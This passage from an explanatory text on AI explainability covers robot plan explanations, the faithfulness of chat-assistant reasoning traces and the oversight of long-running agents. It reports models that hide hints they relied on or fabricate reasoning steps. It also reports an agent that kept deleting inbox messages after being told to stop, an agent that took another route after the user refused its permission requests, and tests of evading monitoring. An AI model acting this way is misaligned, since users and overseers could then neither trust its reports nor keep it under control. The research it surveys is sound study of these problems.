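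In another experiment, by Selkowitz and colleagues, people watched a robot accompany a squad of soldiers. Participants understood the robot best when the display included the robot's predicted outcomes but not its uncertainty. They may have had less use for the uncertainty than Mercado and colleagues' participants, who had to choose between two plans.

### The smallest correction to a user's map

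An operator may find a robot's plan puzzling even when she can see every step. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue that this often happens because her model of the situation differs from the robot's. A model here includes the state of the world, the goal, and what each action requires and achieves. They propose "model reconciliation", in which the robot explains its plan by correcting her model just enough that the plan looks like the best one available.

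Suppose a robot is searching a damaged building for a casualty, and a commander outside follows it on a map drawn before the accident. There are three ways to reach the casualty.

| Route | Length | Commander's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| North door | 20 metres | Open | Blocked |
| Workshop | 30 metres | Open | Blocked |
| Loading bay | 50 metres | Open | Open |

The robot goes through the loading bay, which looks 30 metres longer than necessary to the commander. Telling her "The north door is blocked" only reduces the apparent detour to 20 metres, because she would then expect the robot to go through the workshop. Once she learns that the workshop is blocked too, the loading bay is the best route on her map as well. The first message would have been a full explanation if the north door had been the only difference between the maps and there had been no route through the workshop.

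In symbols, let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and let C\*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. If H is the user's model and H′ is her model after the explanation, the explanation is complete when

C(π, H′) = C\*(H′).

In the example, the left side stays at 50. The right side starts at 20, rises to 30 after the first correction, and reaches 50 after the second. Chakraborti and colleagues' program searches for the smallest set of corrections that makes the two sides equal.

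The result answers van Fraassen's question, "why this and not that?" A description of the loading bay would not answer it, since the commander already knows the bay is open. If the robot sent her every difference between the maps, the list might include dozens of fallen shelves that have nothing to do with its route.

The shortest explanation can stop working later. For example, the accident might also have opened a hole in the east wall and blocked a gate behind it. Neither fact would matter while the commander didn't know about the hole. But if the robot later mentioned the hole to explain a different trip, she might notice a 25-metre route through the hole and the gate, and the loading bay would look like a mistake again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no later correction can undo it. The robot's original explanation would have had to include the blocked gate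 to be monotonic.

The method also works for mistaken beliefs about what a robot can do. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Someone who thinks this is a waste of time might skip it, and the robot could topple over. To correct the mistake, the robot only needs to explain that moving requires a tucked arm. It doesn't need to mention crouching because, in Fetch's model, tucking the arm also lowers the body.

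Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) later studied the idea with people in a paper also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In one experiment, 22 students played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Those with no limit on what they could mark mostly marked every difference. Most of those asked to give as little information as possible produced the same minimal explanations as the program. Participants generally agreed that map corrections were necessary but were less sure they were sufficient, and many added written comments.

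That experiment shows that people explain routes this way, but not that the explanations help the people who receive them. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports that users in the map studies also understood such explanations. However, understanding why a robot took a route is easier than noticing that the route was bad.

### What the method assumes about the user

To find the smallest correction, the robot needs to know what the user already believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has her complete model, written in the same formal language as its own, but acknowledge that in practice it would have to learn her model. If the robot wrongly assumed that the commander had heard about the workshop, it would tell her only about the north door, and she would still think it had chosen badly.

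Members of a search team may share a map, but *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume such shared knowledge between people and the robots that assist them, because describing everything one believes is tedious. A user may not realise that the robot is unaware of an object she can see in front of her. The paper proposes an approach that works without an explicit model of the user's beliefs and can also explain disagreements about the current state of the world.

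The method also assumes that the user can plan as well as the robot. She can easily see which of three routes is shortest, but if there are hundreds, she might have a perfectly accurate map and still not see why the robot's choice is best. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several explanations can tie for the fewest corrections, and that users value some of them more than others.

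The most serious assumption is that the robot's model is correct, because every correction brings the user's model closer to the robot's. If a rescue crew cleared the north door ten minutes ago and the robot's map is out of date, its explanation could replace the commander's true belief with a false one. But she also learns from the explanation which fact to check, and can radio the crew. A robot that silently took the long route would give her no clue that its map was wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that she could respond by correcting the robot's model. However, their definition of a good explanation requires only that the plan look best to her, so an explanation could meet it even when a better plan exists.

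### Before, during or after the action

An explanation before an action lets the user prepare for it or prevent it. The commander can stop the robot from entering the loading bay if she knows the floor there is weak. In an emergency, there may be no time to explain first. For example, a car that waited for its driver to consider an obstacle before braking would hit it.

A message sent during the action takes some of the user's attention away from the task. A driver has to steer while she listens, and a commander may be directing several teams. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator under time pressure might need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, without the reasoning. Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested this idea or checked whether extra work would cancel the benefits of transparency. So Mercado and colleagues' finding that detailed displays did not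 slow people down may not apply to a driver with one second to react.

An explanation given after the action can still improve the user's mental model. Someone who learns why Fetch crouched will not try to skip that step next time. Later explanations can also be longer and cover events that nobody foresaw. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) describes explanations that identify what caused an unexpected failure while a robot was carrying out its plan. It also notes that people don't always want the same amount of detail, and cites a proposal for robots to offer explanations at several levels.

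Explanations given at these times can complement each other. Koo and colleagues suggest using short messages whose meaning both sides have agreed on beforehand. For example, a driver could learn when she buys the car that "Obstacle ahead" means the car is about to brake and she must keep steering. Those two words would then convey the full message in under a second, and the car could store the details for her to read after she parks.

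A robot can sometimes avoid having to explain its actions by doing what people expect. Researchers call this explicable planning, and it usually means choosing a somewhat worse plan. A warehouse robot might take a longer path along a marked lane so that workers can predict where it will go. Workers carrying heavy boxes then don't have to follow an explanation, but this doesn't work when the expected route is blocked.

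### Driving models that give reasons in words

Some newer driving models generate commands to steer and brake along with sentences about the road, such as "slowing for a cyclist." These sentences are more informative than a fixed phrase but may be less reliable. In Koo and colleagues' simulator, the same hazard triggered both the braking and the message, so "Obstacle ahead" was always true. A driving model might slow down because of a shadow on the road and still generate a sentence about the cyclist, because people usually slow down for cyclists.

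A developer can check whether the model really slows down because of a cyclist by editing the cyclist out of a recording and seeing whether it still slows down, much as the bank could test its neural network. The developer has to do this before the car is on the road, because a driver who hears "slowing for a cyclist" can check only whether there is a cyclist. Researchers have devised related tests for the written reasoning of chat assistants.

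## Chat assistants and whether their stated reasoning is true

A chat assistant can give reasons for almost anything it writes. If a user asks why it recommended one laptop over another, it may write a fluent paragraph about battery life and weight. Like the driving model's sentence about a cyclist, that paragraph may give good reasons that aren't the ones that decided the output. Researchers often test chat assistants by adding something to the question and checking whether the stated reasoning mentions it.

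### How a model writes an answer, a trace and an explanation

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. It reads the conversation so far, calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and picks one of the more likely ones. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical weights, so the assistant, like an image classifier, has no written rules to show users.

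The model produces a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, in the same way. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes models that generate this text before responding, which helps them plan and compare alternatives. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the trace can affect the answer. For example, a model that has written "3 × 147 = 441" can use 441 in its next step.

An explanation requested after the answer cannot have affected that answer. The model reads the conversation, including its own answer, and generates a plausible reply to "How did you get that?" MYCIN answered HOW questions from its history tree, but a language model keeps no such record. It can draw on some of the internal values it computed while processing the earlier text, but nothing ensures that its explanation or its reasoning trace reports them.

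### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes tools that identify concepts inside a model and trace how these affect one another and the output. One of its examples is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

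The researchers found that the model used two routes in parallel to add the numbers. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the one and add the tens. This justification is sound, because the method does give 95, but it isn't a faithful explanation of how the model got the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. The model may therefore have given a false account because it lacked access to its own method, rather than because it was trying to hide it.

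The mistake is harmless here because the user can easily check the sum. A more troubling example came when the model had to find the cosine of a large number. Its written steps sometimes described a calculation, but the researchers found no sign that it had done one. When the prompt suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. Yet when it had to find the square root of 0.64, its written steps were faithful, and the researchers could see it computing the square root of 64 on the way. A reader could not have told the real steps from the invented ones by their style.

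This is the most direct evidence available, but the tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation. In 2025, understanding the result for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work.

### The hint test

A quicker test needs no access to the model's internals. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention it. If a model switches on 40 of 100 questions and its trace mentions the hint on 10 of those, its faithfulness rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because the hint didn't change the answer.

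Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Some prompts included example questions whose right answer was always in the same position, and others suggested an answer. The models shifted towards the answers these cues favoured, but their written reasoning gave other reasons and did not mention the cues.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that used a hint in the question while denying that they had seen it.

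More recent models have scored higher. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 498 exam questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The newest of these models dated from early 2026. The hints changed the models' answers 10,276 times, and another language model then judged whether each trace relied on the hint. On average 69.7% did, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

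| Hint | Traces that acknowledged relying on it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The models' explanations were least likely to mention the influence of a model's own supposed earlier answer. That matters for everyday use because an assistant's real earlier answers stay in the conversation and can influence what it writes next.

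The rise from 25% and 39% to about 70% doesn't show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 74.8% in the second. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The result also depends on the scoring method. In a companion paper, Young (2026) scored the same traces in three ways and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%.

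For the professor hint, a method that began by searching for phrases such as "the professor believes" gave a rate of 97.3%, compared with the judge's 53.9%. The judge required the trace to depend on the hint, not just mention it. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often argued as if his opinion had made no difference.

### Influences that nobody planted in the question

Many users give assistants access to their email, notes or browsing history. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, tested whether models' reasoning traces mention the influence of such material. In one scenario, the model writes about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. It can learn the user's politics from her message or from something a tool retrieved. The information may be a direct summary of her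 views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer them.

The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, including some of the largest of 2026. When answers matched the user's preference, they checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. In every model, traces recorded this decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Traces also recorded it less often when the model had to infer the preference.

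Some of these matches may have been coincidences, and a faithful trace would not mention a cue that had no effect. Each scenario had versions with cues pointing to opposite sides, so a model that ignored the cues and always took a side would match half of them. The observed match rates were between 43% and 58%. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the cue, but they may not have eliminated it.

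They also tried instructing the models to cite the source of every relevant piece of information and state how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in openness between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message. Users therefore can't assume that an assistant will disclose its influences when asked.

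Unfaithful reasoning also occurs on questions without any cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that answered "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" At least one answer must be wrong, although each may come with a plausible argument. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds cases in which the trace contains no false reason but omits an important part of the decision.

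At the end of 2026, the traces of open-weight models usually acknowledge an obvious hint, but the rate varies greatly between models and falls when the influence is less obvious. Comparable figures for the leading closed models are harder to get because outsiders generally see only summaries of their traces.

### The case for reading traces

The best argument for trusting reasoning traces is that a model sometimes cannot solve a problem without writing out its steps. It can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a long problem it has to store intermediate results in the text and read them back. If it relies on those results, the trace contains part of the process that produced the answer.

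Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested when this happens. They took problems that a model had answered correctly, changed one step in its trace, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. If the model relied on the written steps, the error should lead to a wrong answer. These are the results for Gemma 2, a small Google model.

| Type of question | Model's usual accuracy | Inserted errors that led to a wrong answer |
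|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the school problems, the model almost always ignored the changed step and still reached the right answer. It relied on its written steps much more when the questions were hard. The researchers had used different kinds of error for the school problems, but difficulty still mattered when they kept the kind of error the same. On a harder set of arithmetic problems, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

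The experiments covered only small, older models, and one that had been trained to reason corrected more of the inserted errors. A trace can also influence an answer yet omit other things that influenced it. Still, the results suggest that checking traces helps users most on hard problems, where an error in the trace is more likely to have affected the answer.

Anthropic's developer guide has a trace that is easy to check. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the model divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders:

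1071 = 2 × 462 + 147

462 = 3 × 147 + 21

147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The answer is 21, the last nonzero remainder. If the second line had ended in 31, a reader could have found the mistake by multiplying 3 by 147 and subtracting the result from 462, without knowing whether the model really used this method.

Some researchers also think the hint test is too harsh. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that it counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model computes many things in parallel and has to leave most of them out to write a single line of argument. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

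*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers a reason why models omit the hint. Sentences in a trace generally help the model reach an answer, and mentioning the hint may not. The hint can still steer the reasoning as the model writes it, so the trace need not be an explanation made up after the model has settled on an answer.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* takes a more practical view. It argues that the important question is what a reader can learn about a model's behaviour from its trace, which doesn't require the trace to be completely faithful. It gives the example of a trace that leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4, which a reader who knows the sum can still follow.

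### The case against trusting them

An explanation's omissions matter most when they hide what decided the answer, and the explanation can then mislead the user as much as a false one. Suppose an assistant finds an old email in which the user praised one brand of laptop, recommends that brand because of it, and lists only battery life and weight as reasons. Both reasons may be accurate, but if she has since changed her mind about the brand, she needs to know about the email and has no reason to look for it.

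Traces can also be little help in detecting this kind of influence. Gema and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read transcripts and score how far each answer had been tailored to the user. When it could see the traces, it scored the tailored answer higher than the untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, at most two percentage points more often than without them. The improvement was clear only when the preference was in the user's message.

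Jia and Mu also point out that on easy tasks, where the model doesn't depend on its written steps, the trace reveals little about how it reached the answer. A problem that one model has to write out may be easy for its successor, so traces could become less informative as models improve. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that monitorability fell substantially in GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, although OpenAI cautions that its findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring.

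The length of a trace is not a reliable sign of its faithfulness either. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, but Young compared typical trace lengths across models and found no consistent relationship. A long trace can still make a reader more confident, as longer explanations did in the laboratory.

### Full traces, summaries and hidden traces

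All of this assumes that the user can see the trace, which many products don't show. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can get the full trace from the company's open-weight models, but notes that its hosted models don't provide it. Like gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 provides its full trace.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide that contains the divisor example, developers who build products on Claude never get the full trace. Several models may also refuse a request to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, return no reasoning text unless the developer requests it. Anthropic says that summaries keep the key ideas while preventing misuse. The developer then decides how much of the summary to show users.

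| What the user sees | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| Full trace | Search for an influence, find the step where an error began, and compare the trace with the answer |
| Summary | See the general approach and check any steps it includes |
| Answer only | Check the answer, and ask for an explanation written afterwards |

If the summary doesn't mention the email about laptops, she can't tell whether the trace left it out or the model that wrote the summary did. Even if the summary is faithful to the trace, the trace may not be faithful to the computation.

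Users who see only the answer miss more with some models than with others. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the traces and answers of the same twelve models for words connected with the hints. The results below cover the 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
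| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found no sign of the hint in about 67% of cases, compared with 12% for someone who also read the traces. The difference was greatest for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose traces contained words referring to the hint 93% of the time and whose answers never did. For Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, such words appeared in the trace but not in the answer only 19.6% of the time.

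The search probably overestimates how much the traces disclose, because its keywords included common words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could appear in a long trace for other reasons. But even a trace that only mentions the professor gives the user something to ask about, which most of the answers did not do.

### What a user can check for herself

Users can check much of what an assistant writes without relying on its explanation of its reasoning. Sources are the simplest case, because a user can look one up and see whether it exists and supports the claim. Users shouldn't leave this check to the assistant. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that language models trusted sources with impossible statistics about as much as sources with valid ones, and that letting the models reason first did not help.

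A user can repeat a calculation, and the answer is sometimes easier to check than the working. To confirm that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, she can divide both by 21 to get 51 and 22, which have no common factor above 1. She can test a spreadsheet formula on a few rows where she already knows the result. This may reveal an error that a convincing explanation would hide, though it won't prove that the formula always works.

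Some systems are designed so that users can check part of the process. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a computer program, and running the program produces the answer. The program is a faithful account of the calculation, much like MYCIN's rules. The user still has to check that the program represents her question correctly, and the method doesn't work for open-ended questions that can't be translated into code.

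Users have to take more on trust when a chat assistant describes its own process. If it writes that it considered five laptops, compared independent reviews or double-checked a figure, the sentence alone is not evidence that it did. A log of its web searches is better evidence if the software records each search as it happens, because the model doesn't write that log from memory. Even then, the log shows only which pages the assistant retrieved, not how they affected its recommendation.

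Asking a model to review its own reasoning can help, but it may raise many false alarms. In one test from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its answers to 69 questions in separate chats. It flagged all 13 answers in which people had confirmed an illogical shortcut, but also 40 of the other 56.

A user can also run a rough version of the hint test. If she told the assistant that her brother prefers one laptop, she can start a new conversation and ask again without mentioning his opinion. She should turn off any memory of earlier chats and repeat both versions a few times, because answers can vary by chance. If the recommendation usually changes, her brother's opinion probably influenced it, even if the explanation mentions only battery life. If it stays the same, she should still check the battery life in an independent test, because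 the assistant may have the figure wrong.

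## Agents that carry out long tasks for a user

Agents that carry out long tasks search websites, edit files, run programs and make purchases, often working for minutes or hours between messages to the user. If a chat assistant recommends the wrong laptop, the user can check the recommendation before spending any money, but an agent may already have bought the laptop. Afterwards, the user may need an explanation of dozens of actions she did not watch, including choices she did not know the task involved.

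### From a request to a result

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to "let customers cancel their orders". The agent is a language model with ordinary software around it. The model writes either a message to the owner or a tool call, which is a structured instruction such as "open the file that stores orders". The software carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes a final message. A run might go like this:

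1. The agent reads the shop's code to find out how it handles orders.
2. It writes a plan: add a cancel button, change the order's status and email the customer.
3. The owner approves the plan, and the agent edits six files.
4. Before the agent runs a command that alters the customer database, the software pauses and asks the owner for permission.
5. A test fails, so the agent reads the error message, corrects the code and runs the tests again.
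6. The agent reports that customers can now cancel orders and that all the tests pass.

Everything in the final report may be true, but the request was underspecified, meaning that it left some choices to the agent. The agent had to decide whether a customer can cancel after the parcel has left the warehouse, whether she gets her money back automatically, and whether the shop keeps a record of the cancelled order. It made all three decisions through the way it wrote the code. If it also wrote the tests, they check only that the code does what the agent chose.

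The software's log of tool calls is good evidence of what the agent did. The model's written reasons are weaker evidence of why it did it, as with chat assistants. Neither will list the choices the task left open unless the model happened to write about them.

The same software can also check each tool call against a set of rules, then allow it, refuse it or ask the user. This is stronger protection than an instruction in the request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

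### The aquarium tickets

In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) describe a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children aged 7 to 9 and six adults. She gives the ages because she expects a lower price for children. When the agent returns a total, she reviews its steps, confirms that the price matches the aquarium's website and fits her budget, and tells the agent to buy the tickets. On the day of the trip, she learns that she owes a surcharge. The agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state, but some did not qualify for the residents' price.

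The teacher checked the record carefully, and it was accurate. The price was correct for the request she had typed but wrong for her class. To catch the mistake, she needed to know that there were two prices. Van Fraassen's question, "why this and not that?", doesn't help a user who is unaware of the alternative.

A more capable agent could make the same mistake, because the missing fact was about her pupils, not the aquarium. The agent could have asked her, but a long task contains many such choices, and a user who had to answer a question about each might as well do the work herself. It could also have guessed from what it knew about her, though no agent knows everything relevant about its user.

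In data analysis, choices like this can reverse the answer. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same data and question but told them to hold opposite beliefs. One question was whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models, varying choices such as which people to include and which factors to adjust for, then picked one to report. Agents with the anti-immigration belief tended to find that immigration reduces support, while those with the pro-immigration belief tended to find that it increases support. A gap between the two groups remained even when the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration and support were unrelated.

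Across four such questions, an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of 160 reports (86%). People with doctoral-level statistical training also reviewed 40 of the analyses. Three reviewers judged each analysis, and at least two of the three passed 31 (78%). The reviewers read a summary like the one in a published article, which described the chosen model but not the other 99. They often disagreed, so a pass does not prove quality. Still, a user who read only the final report would have had little chance of discovering that an equally respectable analysis reached the opposite conclusion.

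### Showing the paths the agent did not take

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at the University of Washington propose that an agent should finish the task without interrupting the user, then show her what would have happened if it had chosen differently, in a display they call an Agentic Path Map. For the aquarium, the map could be as simple as two totals, one for residents and one for visitors from elsewhere.

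The researchers tested the idea on data analysis with 48 people who knew some statistics but were not experts. Each person considered two questions, one about whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and the other about fights between capuchin monkeys. For each question, the researchers had nine analyses based on choices that experts considered defensible, with results that ranged from negative to positive. Participants first gave their own estimate. They then saw either a single analysis or a chart of several, with the choices behind each, and gave a new estimate. The single analysis always had the lowest or highest result of the nine.

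The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result with a standard formula, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (later belief − earlier belief) / (advice − earlier belief).

If someone believes the answer is 10, sees advice of 50 and moves to 40, their weight of advice is (40 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

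The table shows how the results changed when people saw several analyses instead of one, and when they saw nine instead of three. The ranges in brackets are the values most compatible with the data. Participants rated mental load on scales from 1 to 9.

| Measure | Several analyses instead of one | Nine instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | −0.28 (−0.41 to −0.15) | −0.08 (−0.25 to 0.10) |
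| Time spent reviewing | +138 seconds (103 to 173) | +26 seconds (−64 to 115) |
| Load from the difficulty of the material | +0.67 (0.24 to 1.09) | +0.35 (−0.56 to 1.24) |
| Load from the way it was presented | +0.41 (0.01 to 0.80) | +0.11 (−0.77 to 0.97) |
| Effort that helps learning | +0.18 (−0.15 to 0.51) | −0.17 (−0.84 to 0.49) |

A drop of 0.28 is large. In the example, it would cut the weight from 0.75 to 0.47 and leave the person at about 29 instead of 40. The display with several analyses took more than two extra minutes to read and was somewhat more mentally demanding, but about two thirds of the participants preferred it.

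Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe the drop as a reduction in overreliance, but they use the term more loosely than usual, because every analysis was defensible. The alternatives could also help most because people were shown an extreme result. An agent that reported a result near the middle would have misled them less. The researchers also departed from their registered plan by discarding very high and very low weights. People who saw several analyses gave estimates closer to the middle of the nine results but were hardly less certain of those estimates, which is odd after seeing defensible analyses contradict one another.

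It is unclear from the experiment whether nine analyses help more than three. The estimates suggest that going from three to nine helps less than going from one to several, but with 24 people in each group, the effect of going from three to nine could be anything from a small loss to a sizeable benefit. Three might be a sensible number to show a reader, but it would not necessarily save the agent any work. The three in the experiment were the lowest, middle and highest results, and the agent has to run the other analyses to know which those are.

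The study's most useful finding may be that people seldom thought of alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 participants named a specific different model or factor to adjust for. Another ten said vaguely that they would change the model or the factors. Designers who give users a complete record of the agent's work and hope they will question its choices are therefore relying on something most of these participants did not do, even though they had studied statistics.

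### Sidecar and the agent's unasked decisions

The user gets a path map only after the work is over. If the shop owner could see during the run that the agent was about to refund every cancelled order automatically, she could stop it before it built anything on that assumption.

For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent work, hoping to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after noticing the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But mostly they found the agent's reasoning trace hard to follow and felt they were wasting time. When they switched to something else, they tended to lose track of the task.

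The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, then built Sidecar, a chat panel that sits beside the agent. A second language model reads the conversation, the trace and the code as they appear, and lists decisions that the user's request did not specify. Someone building a website for a shared dinner might see that the agent has picked a formula for how many dishes the guests should bring, and can open that item to read the relevant code. The panel also suggests ideas, such as tracking allergies, and answers questions, but it cannot change the agent's work.

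Sixteen people from a large technology company each did one task with Sidecar and one without. Half built small web tools and half made short videos. The typical wait was a little over a minute. Participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs when they had Sidecar, compared with 35% when they didn't.

| Statement or measure | Median without Sidecar | Median with Sidecar | p |
|---|---|---|---|
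| My attention drifted away from the task | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.018 |
| I made more progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.004 |
| I considered alternatives I would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.021 |
| I understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.268 |
| Noticing decisions the AI took unasked | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.242 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.003 |

The last three rows matter most for explanation. In interviews, six participants said Sidecar helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, wanted something else and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person hadn't understood what the agent was doing until they saw the finished screen. But participants' ratings for understanding the agent and for noticing choices they hadn't asked for did not rise significantly, while mental demand doubled.

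With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. The rating is also a poor measure of whether users noticed the agent's choices, because they can't report the ones they missed. A better test would list the choices the agent had made and count how many each user could name. Pu and colleagues also did not compare the quality of the finished tools and videos. Participants had either the whole panel or none of it, so the benefits could have come from the chat rather than the list of decisions.

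Participants spent some of the added effort thinking about the task itself, which they welcomed. They spent the rest working out what a suggestion meant and how it related to the agent's work. A designer who did not write code saw decisions about an algorithm that she was happy to leave to the agent, but she wanted to know where the spacing and font had come from. A full list of the decisions an agent makes without asking would overwhelm users, so Sidecar has to choose which ones to show, and users still can't see the ones it leaves out.

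### What people do with permission requests

Many agents interrupt the user only to ask permission. They tell the user what they are about to do but not what they have assumed. Such an agent would have asked the teacher something like "Buy 56 tickets?", and she would have said yes because she had already checked the price.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). Requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges made 77% of respondents more careful, and unexpected requests did the same for 64%. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they bypassed the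 prompts altogether because having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

These figures are self-reported, and the true ones are probably less flattering. Salerno and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests, and connect it with approval fatigue. The figure alone does not prove that people have stopped reading the requests, since most may be harmless. Suppose a user would regret approving 5 of every 100 requests. If she approves 93, she may have refused all five and two harmless ones, or she may have refused seven harmless ones and approved all five.

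Yan could tell these apart because Yan knew which requests were bad. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another had an AI reviewer decide. A third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

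Setting rules in advance gave the weakest protection of the three arrangements. It blocked 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than case-by-case approval and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer. The main reason was that people put off most decisions and then approved the actions when asked. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent those decisions back to them during the run, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The rules did reduce the number of approval requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but they did not reliably reduce the total time once setting the rules was included. The three arrangements differed in several ways, so the experiment does not show why people with rules approved more.

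One user interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. This is useful if the new route is harmless, but the user could not tell whether it avoided what the refusals were meant to prevent. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they are ruling out one action or a whole approach. Other interviewees had seen agents stay within their permissions and still do too much, for example by changing several projects when the user's request concerned only one.

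### When the agent decides not to speak

If an agent works for an hour without sending a message, the user cannot tell whether it faced no difficult choices or made ten of them on its own.

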